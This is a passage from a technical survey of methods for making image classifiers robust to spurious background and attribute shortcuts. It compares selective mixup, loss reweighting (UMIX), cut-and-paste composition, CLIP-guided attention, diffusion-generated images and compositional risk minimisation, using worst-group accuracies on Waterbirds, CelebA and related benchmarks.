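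Yearbook provides a second piece of evidence that doesn't depend on the swap. For each test period, Teney and colleagues compared each pairing rule's accuracy with how closely its training images matched that period, in class shares and in the images themselves. In seven of the nine periods, a closer match went with higher accuracy. The relationship was reversed in the first two periods, where the classes are even less balanced than in the training data, so balancing the training classes makes the training data match the test data less closely.

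This failure matters less for worst-group accuracy, which always rewards attention to rare groups, than for accuracy on whatever data arrive next. Teney and colleagues point out that nobody knows in advance how real data will shift, so gains that depend on a more balanced test set are partly due to how the benchmarks happen to be built.

### Putting the weights inside the mixup loss

If rebalancing does much of the work, one could leave the pairs random and rebalance the loss. Han and colleagues do this in UMIX, which multiplies each image's part of the mixup loss by a weight. The loss on a blend x̃ of images i and j becomes

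wᵢλ ℓ(f(x̃), yᵢ) + wⱼ(1 − λ) ℓ(f(x̃), yⱼ)

where wᵢ and wⱼ are the weights of the two images. With both weights equal to 1, this is ordinary mixup.

UMIX doesn't need recorded attributes. It first trains a network in the ordinary way and records which images the network misclassifies in each epoch. The *uncertainty* uᵢ is the share of the recorded epochs in which the network got image i wrong, and the weight is

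wᵢ = 1 + ηuᵢ

On Waterbirds, Han and colleagues recorded for 50 epochs, starting at epoch 50, and set η = 80. An image that the network always classified correctly has a weight of 1, and one it always misclassified has a weight of 81. Averaging over many epochs makes the guess depend less on when training stops than in *Just Mix Once*, which uses a single epoch. Mislabelled images would also get large weights, but Han and colleagues assume there are none.

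The weights also change the labels. In their 2023 extension of the method, Han and colleagues show that the loss above equals ordinary cross-entropy on the blend, multiplied by an overall weight

w̄ = wᵢλ + wⱼ(1 − λ)

and with a label that gives image i's class the share wᵢλ/w̄ instead of λ. Suppose a blend contains 30% of a waterbird on land that the first network misclassified half of the time, so that its weight is 41. The other 70% is a landbird on land with a weight of 1. Then w̄ = 0.3 × 41 + 0.7 × 1 = 13, and the share of "waterbird" in the label is 12.3/13, or 95%. Ordinary mixup would have labelled the same picture 30% "waterbird". UMIX gives it 13 times as much influence and labels it almost entirely as the rare bird, even though that bird is the fainter of the two.

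A blend whose background is all land and whose label is nearly all "waterbird" counteracts the shortcut from background to label. Blends of two common images usually have weights near 1, so UMIX behaves like random mixup on them.

The 2023 version can also use recorded groups. Each image then gets the weight exp(C/√n_g), where n_g is the number of training images in its group and C is a constant the user tunes. At C = 20, a waterbird on land would have about ten times the weight of a landbird on land. Weights inversely proportional to group size would make that ratio 62.

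### Whether the weights need the mixing

Han and colleagues argue that weights alone stop working in large networks. Once a network has fitted every training image, the loss on each is close to zero, so multiplying it by 81 changes little. The network may have memorised the rare images without learning what they have in common. Blending images prevents this memorisation because every epoch produces new blends. The loss on a blend of two classes also has a minimum well above zero, so the weights continue to matter until the end of training.

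Their results allow a comparison of weighting with and without mixing, both for methods that use recorded groups in training and for methods that do not. Just Train Twice represents weighting alone when the groups are unknown. The worst-group accuracies are:

| Method | Recorded groups in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | No | 86.0% | 81.1% | 67.4% |
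| UMIX | No | 90.0 ± 1.1% | 85.3 ± 4.1% | 70.1 ± 0.9% |
| Weights alone | Yes | 88.0 ± 1.3% | 83.3 ± 2.8% | 69.2 ± 0.9% |
| Weights with mixup | Yes | 91.6 ± 0.2% | 90.6 ± 0.6% | 73.3 ± 0.3% |

Weighting with mixing outperforms weighting alone in all six comparisons, by 2.7 to 7.3 points. But weighting alone achieves most of the combined method's gain over ordinary training. With recorded groups, it achieves 87% of that gain on Waterbirds, 83% on CelebA and 76% on CivilComments. Random mixup without weights did not help on Waterbirds or CelebA. The weights therefore seem to be essential, and mixing seems to add a smaller gain once they are in place.

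Even that smaller amount is uncertain, because the rows differ in more than mixing. Han and colleagues tuned their own method with an automatic search but took most of the competing results from earlier papers, including the row for weights alone, which also uses a different weighting scheme. On Waterbirds, Yao and colleagues' combination of random mixup and upweighting scored 6 points lower than Han and colleagues' combination, and also lower than upweighting alone. Differences in weighting and tuning can apparently matter more than whether mixing is used.

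UMIX mixes images in a training step with probability σ and otherwise uses unmixed images with the same weights. Setting σ to 0 would be an easy and fairer test, because it removes mixing but keeps the weights and code the same. Neither paper's main comparison of components includes this setting. Han and colleagues used σ = 0.5 for their best results on Waterbirds and CelebA, so about half of the training steps in those runs were already unmixed.

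Choosing the final model by average validation accuracy, which requires no group labels, reduced UMIX's worst-group accuracy only slightly, to 88.9% on Waterbirds and 84.6% on CelebA. *Just Mix Once* lost more accuracy with the same selection method, at least on Waterbirds.

Han and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for combining mixup with weighting, which applies to generalised linear models such as logistic regression. They bound the gap between the weighted loss on the training data and on new data. Without mixup, the bound grows with √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n the number of examples. The bound for UMIX replaces d with the number of independent directions in which the weighted data vary, which can be much smaller. But a smaller bound does not prove that the gap is smaller, and the theorem concerns the average weighted loss, not the error in the worst group.

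### What defenders of mixing can reply

The Waterbirds result of Teney and colleagues comes mainly from linear classifiers on the fixed features of a pretrained ResNet-50, so the network couldn't learn better features from the blends. If they also mixed the features instead of the images, the least-squares result for random pairs suggests that mixing could change little. The main experiment was therefore arguably a weak test of whether mixing helps. Teney and colleagues report similar results for fully trained networks, which weakens this objection, although they tested fewer methods there.

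A better reply is that mixing may reduce memorisation. Under "same attribute, different class", an unmixed pass through Waterbirds shows each of the 56 waterbirds on land about 32 times. The same images form 195,888 different pairs with the landbirds on land, and each pair can appear with any mixing weight. A network trained for hundreds of epochs may memorise 56 photographs long before it has seen all those blends. Teney and colleagues kept the model from the best validation epoch, which limits the harm from memorisation and so hides part of the benefit mixing might have. Someone without a validation set that covers the rare groups could not choose the epoch this way. Training to the end with and without mixing, then comparing worst-group accuracy, would test this reply directly.

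Teney and colleagues also tested each pairing rule separately, while LISA alternates between two on Waterbirds. If it uses both equally often, waterbirds on land fill 24% of the places in the pairs and landbirds on water fill 26%, close to the 25% each would have under equal resampling. Mixing might help more at those shares than under either rule alone, but Yao and colleagues did not train on LISA's pairs without mixing them, so we can't tell from their results whether it does.

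Selective mixup needs no less information than resampling, because anyone who can form LISA's pairs can also sample all groups equally often. Resampling is also simpler, and it allows a separate choice about whether and how to mix. The best choice was class-balanced resampling with same-class mixing on Yearbook, and group-balanced resampling without mixing on CivilComments. A pairing rule determines both the resampling and the mixing, so harm from one can hide a benefit from the other.

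Methods that estimate which examples are conflicting need the same control, which the comparisons for InterpoLL still lacked in 2025. InterpoLL's blends give the minority partner a quarter of the weight on average, so the unmixed control would replace a quarter of the majority examples with minority examples of the same class. Minority examples would then have the same share of the training weight with either method, so any difference in accuracy would come from the blending.

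## Supplying a combination that has no examples

In the harsher version of Waterbirds, two of the four groups are empty. Liu and colleagues give these training counts:

| Class | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 1,101 | 0 |
| Landbird | 0 | 3,694 |

LISA's pairing rules cannot form any pairs here, because every pair needs a conflicting example. A "different class" rule still produces pairs, but the label and the background agree in every blend. Resampling cannot draw examples from an empty group, so it can only balance the two classes.

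Liu and colleagues ran several methods on both versions of the data set. The worst-group accuracies were:

| Method | 5% conflicting examples | No conflicting examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 64.9% | 46.4% |
| Upweighting | 89.3% | 56.4% |
| Group DRO | 87.2% | 56.5% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.4% | 61.3% |

Upweighting and group DRO each lose more than 30 points. Just Train Twice loses 25, because its first network's mistakes can no longer include conflicting examples. No method falls to the 0% that a classifier using only the background would get, probably because the networks start from weights trained on ImageNet, which contains many bird species.

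To do better, a method needs information that the labelled images lack, such as where the bird is, what a waterbird on land looks like, or how birds and backgrounds combine.

### Cutting out the bird and pasting it

Hosseini Noohdani, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Decompose-and-Compose*, build images of the rare groups out of images from the common ones:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way.
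2. Compute an attribution map for each training image, which scores every pixel by how much it contributed to the prediction.
3. Hide the lowest-scoring 20% of the pixels, then 40%, and so on, and record the loss each time. The loss stays low until the hidden area reaches something the network relies on, and then it jumps. The mask keeps the pixels that are still visible just before the jump.
4. In each batch, select the images with the lowest loss (60% of the batch for Waterbirds).
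5. Pair each selected image with one from another class, and paste the part inside its mask onto the part of the partner outside the partner's mask.
6. Retrain only the network's last layer, on the original images and the pasted ones together.

Let m₁ and m₂ be the masks, equal to 1 where they keep a pixel and 0 elsewhere, and let b be the average colour of the batch. The pasted image is

x̂ = m₁x₁ + (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)x₂ + (1 − m₁)m₂b

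and it takes the whole label of x₁. If the masks fit a waterbird on water and a landbird on land, the result is a waterbird in a forest, with a flat patch of colour where the landbird was.

Mixup applies one weight to a whole image. Pasting gives each pixel its own weight of 0 or 1, so the convex-hull limit on averages of whole images does not apply. The waterbird's pixels keep their full brightness, and no forest shows through them. CutMix also pastes, but it does not use the bird's location.

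The worst-group accuracies below include results for Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which retrains the last layer on equal numbers of real images from each group. In Dominoes, each image joins a photograph of a car or a truck to a handwritten 0 or 1, and the digit matches the vehicle in 90% of images.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | Dominoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.8% | 41.7% | 61.3% | 72.8% |
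| LISA | 89.2% | 89.3% | 59.8% | – |
| DFR | 92.3% | 88.3% | 72.8% | 90.0% |
| Decompose-and-Compose | 92.3% | 81.9% | 78.3% | 89.2% |

On the version of Waterbirds with 5% conflicting examples, pasting equals DFR without using recorded groups for training, although it uses them in validation. MetaShift comes closer to the problem of empty groups. Its training cats appear only on sofas and beds and its training dogs only with benches and bikes, so no background occurs with both classes. The test photographs show both animals in surroundings absent from training. Pasting gained 17 points on MetaShift, the largest gain of the three methods.

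### When the mask keeps the wrong part

An attribution map marks whatever the network relies on, which may be the lake. On Waterbirds, the ordinary network attended more to the bird than to the background, but on Dominoes it attended more to the digit than to the vehicle. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues therefore run the method twice, once with the original masks and once with inverted masks, and keep the version with the higher worst-group accuracy in validation. The supplement to *Decompose-and-Compose* gives both results:

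| Masks | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | Dominoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.4% | 84.6% | 79% | 19.6% |
| Inverted | 22.6% | 83.9% | 45% | 89.2% |

The wrong choice lowers accuracy by about 66 points on Waterbirds and 70 on Dominoes, because it trains the last layer to label backgrounds or digits. Choosing correctly this way requires validation images from the rare groups. If the validation set has none either, a classifier that uses only the background gets every validation image right, so the mistake can't be detected from accuracy. Someone who knows what the classes mean could still choose by looking at a few masks.

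Masks can also be wrong for individual images. On photographs with a high loss, the network often attends to irrelevant parts, so the pasted image gets the wrong label. The method therefore selects images with a low loss.

On CelebA, the original and inverted masks perform almost equally well, apparently because the network attends to only part of the hair and leaves the rest outside the mask. The hair also carries information other than its colour. About 8% of non-blond people are bald or wear a hat, compared with 0.6% of blond people, and cutting out the hair and pasting it elsewhere preserves that association.

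The classifier could learn to use the flat patches as a new shortcut. The partner image always comes from another class, so a patch shaped like a landbird appears only in pictures labelled "waterbird". The high accuracy on real photographs suggests that this does little harm on Waterbirds, where training also includes the original images.

### Guiding attention with the word "bird"

Liu and colleagues also need to locate the bird, but they take its position from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Their method, SupER, relies on a *superclass*, a category that includes all the classes in the task ("bird" for Waterbirds).

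SupER gives CLIP the text "a bird" and computes a map of the regions that CLIP associates with it. It then trains an encoder that divides its description of each image into two parts, with a separate classifier for each. A penalty pulls the attention map of one classifier towards CLIP's map and that of the other towards the reverse of CLIP's map:

‖M_CLIP − M_bird‖² + ‖(1 − M_CLIP) − M_rest‖²

Both classifiers learn to predict "waterbird" or "landbird", so the second can absorb the background shortcut. At test time, SupER uses only the first.

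On Waterbirds without conflicting examples, SupER reached a worst-group accuracy of 79.7%, while the best of ten other methods reached 62.1%. Ordinary training of the same kind of network on images with the background removed gave 83.0%. With 5% conflicting examples, SupER reached 84.4%, below upweighting's 89.3%. Outside guidance is therefore most useful when the rare groups are missing.

SupER uses CLIP only to locate the bird, which CLIP does much better than identifying the kind of bird. When CLIP was used to classify the images into the two classes directly, its worst-group accuracy was 47.9%, and fine-tuning it on the training images raised this only to 48.8%.

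Replacing "bird" with "waterfowl" or "songbird" lowered the score by at most 1.2 points on this data set, but replacing it with "animal" lowered it by 44.8, which eliminated the whole advantage over ordinary training. Liu and colleagues attribute such losses to a looser match between a general word and the visible features.

The experiment also used some information about the missing groups. The validation set contains 133 waterbirds on land and 466 landbirds on water, and Liu and colleagues stopped training when worst-group accuracy on that set was highest. They did this to make their results comparable with earlier work, and they point out that the method itself needs no group labels. Still, 79.7% is not an estimate of what someone would achieve with no examples of the missing groups.

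A map of the object cannot help when the attribute is part of the object. CLIP's map for "a digit" includes the digit's colour, and its map for "a human" includes signs of both age and gender. On the BFFHQ faces, with 0.5% conflicting examples, SupER reached 62.8% accuracy on conflicting images, compared with 57.0% for ordinary training and 62.2% for Just Train Twice.

### Generating new photographs

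An image generator can add birds and scenes that occur nowhere in the training set. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) uses one to produce more images of rare kinds when attributes are not recorded. It first describes the training images with CLIP and clusters the descriptions within each class. It then assigns each cluster an invented word and fine-tunes Stable Diffusion on prompts of the form "a photo of [class], [invented word]". This teaches the generator what distinguishes each cluster.

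SAGE then merges clusters whose invented words have nearly the same meaning, so that a common kind of image split into several clusters does not count as several rare kinds. Next, it generates as many images as the training set contains, sampling small clusters more often than large ones, and trains a ResNet-50 on the real and generated images together. Finally, it generates a smaller set in which all kinds are equally common and retrains the last layer on it, as DFR does with real images.

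Luo and colleagues tested the parts separately. For the fourth row of this table, they trained on the real images alone and then retrained the last layer on generated ones. That row shows the best result from three set sizes.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.2% | 44.6% | 64.2% |
| With generated images, class name as the only prompt | 70.5% | 44.1% | 65.6% |
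| With generated images of rare clusters | 77.5% | 49.8% | 70.3% |
| Last layer retrained on balanced generated images | 88.6% | 82.6% | 73.4% |
| Full method | 89.5% | 85.7% | 79.1% |

The full method did better than earlier methods that use no recorded groups in training or validation. The best results from those earlier methods were 88.7%, 78.0% and 73.5%. But adding images to the training set raised worst-group accuracy by only four to six points. On Waterbirds and CelebA, retraining the last layer on a balanced set achieves more than 90% of the full gain, so most of the benefit again comes from rebalancing, with generated images in place of rare real ones.

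The size of the balanced set also matters. On MetaShift, the smallest set gave 62.6%, worse than ordinary training, and the largest gave 73.4%. Choosing a size is hard without validation images from the rare groups.

Luo and colleagues warn that the clusters are only proxies for groups, since a small cluster may reflect an unusual pose or lighting instead of a rare background. They measure *purity*, the share of images whose attribute is the most common one in their cluster, and report 93.7% for Waterbirds, 98.2% for CelebA and 72.5% for MetaShift. Treating each class as a single cluster would give 86%, 58% and 63%, so the clustering adds much more information about gender in CelebA than about backgrounds in the other two data sets.

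SAGE also needs examples of a rare combination to produce more. Two of the Waterbirds clusters with mismatched backgrounds contain 25 training images each, and the generator learns the invented words for those clusters from these images. In the version with empty groups, no such cluster exists. Stable Diffusion could probably still draw a gull in a forest, because it learned from a huge collection of captioned pictures, but someone would have to know that the background is the problem and ask for that picture. Luo and colleagues did not test this case.

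Generated images may contain traces of the generator, such as an unusual texture, and these can become a new shortcut. To balance the two-group version, one could add 3,694 generated waterbirds on land and 1,101 generated landbirds on water. Every waterbird on land would then be generated, and every landbird on land would be real. A network could learn to label a bird on land as a waterbird when the texture looks generated, and it would then mislabel real waterbirds on land.

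Generating images of all four groups would not fully solve this problem, because the network could still rely on the background whenever an image looks real. Luo and colleagues mention an earlier method, FFR, that trains first on balanced generated images and then on real ones. If some groups have no real images, however, relying on the background would again reduce the training loss in the second stage.

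### Inferring the missing group from the other three

Mahajan and colleagues create no new images. They assume that class and attribute make separate contributions to the logarithm of an image's probability:

log p(x | class, attribute) = u(x, class) + v(x, attribute) − log Z(class, attribute)

The functions u and v can be as complicated as necessary, and Z is a constant for each group that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The combination with weights +1, −1 and +1 then supplies the missing waterbirds on land, up to a constant that does not depend on the image:

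log p(x | waterbird, land) = log p(x | landbird, land) − log p(x | landbird, water) + log p(x | waterbird, water)

Mahajan and colleagues illustrate this with four round Gaussian clouds, one of which is absent from training. Applied to birds, suppose that each photograph has a bird score and a background score, with averages of 1 or −1 and a variance of 1. The log-probability of a photograph is then minus half its squared distance from the group's average, plus a constant. For a new photograph with a bird score of 1 and a background score of −1, the distances are:

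| Group | Average scores | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | (1, 1) | 4 |
| Landbird on land | (−1, −1) | 4 |
| Landbird on water | (−1, 1) | 8 |
| Waterbird on land (inferred) | (1, −1) | 4 − 8 + 4 = 0 |

The inferred distance is correct because the photograph lies exactly at the average of the missing group. With only the three observed groups, in equal proportions, the best classifier gives this photograph a 47% probability of being a waterbird. Including the inferred group raises that to 88%.

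Compositional risk minimisation (CRM), a method from Mahajan and colleagues, uses a classifier because nobody can write down the probability of a real photograph. It first trains a network to predict class and attribute together. The score for each group is the sum of a class part, an attribute part, the logarithm of the group's share of the training data and a learned offset. CRM then adds the missing group and sets all shares equal. Training never sets an offset for the missing group, so CRM recalculates the offsets as averages over the training images. Keeping the learned offsets instead reduced worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 78.7% to 55.7%.

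In their experiments, Mahajan and colleagues removed one group at a time from both the training and the validation set, then averaged worst-group accuracy over the choice of group:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 43.0% | 39.0% | 7.5% |
| Group DRO | 42.3% | 67.8% | 34.3% |
| Logit correction | 75.5% | 57.4% | 54.3% |
| CRM | 78.7% | 81.8% | 58.7% |
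| CRM, no group removed | 86.0% | 89.0% | 74.7% |

CRM had the best result on all three data sets without any validation images from the missing group. Logit correction, which adjusts a classifier's scores for unequal group sizes, was about three points behind CRM on Waterbirds but 24 points behind on CelebA.

CRM needs the attribute of every training image, and the groups in the training set must be connected in the following way. Each class is linked to every attribute value it occurs with in training, and CRM can infer a missing group if a chain of links joins the group's class to its attribute value. When only waterbirds on land are missing from Waterbirds, the chain runs from waterbird to water to landbird to land. With only the two common groups, no chain exists, so CRM can't infer the other two. In larger tables, CRM needs only a small share of the groups. With ten classes and ten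 attribute values, 19 well-chosen groups out of 100 are enough.

The assumption fails when the attribute changes how a class looks. Suppose that 90% of landbird photographs show the legs on either background, but only 10% of photographs of waterbirds on water do, because swimming birds hide their legs. The additive rule predicts visible legs in only 10% of photographs of waterbirds on land, although the true figure might be 90%. If it were, visible legs would be equally common in both classes on land, but the rule would treat them as nine-to-one evidence for a landbird.

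Data from three groups cannot reveal this error, because u and v can be chosen to fit any three distributions exactly. Only photographs of waterbirds on land could show that the assumption is wrong.
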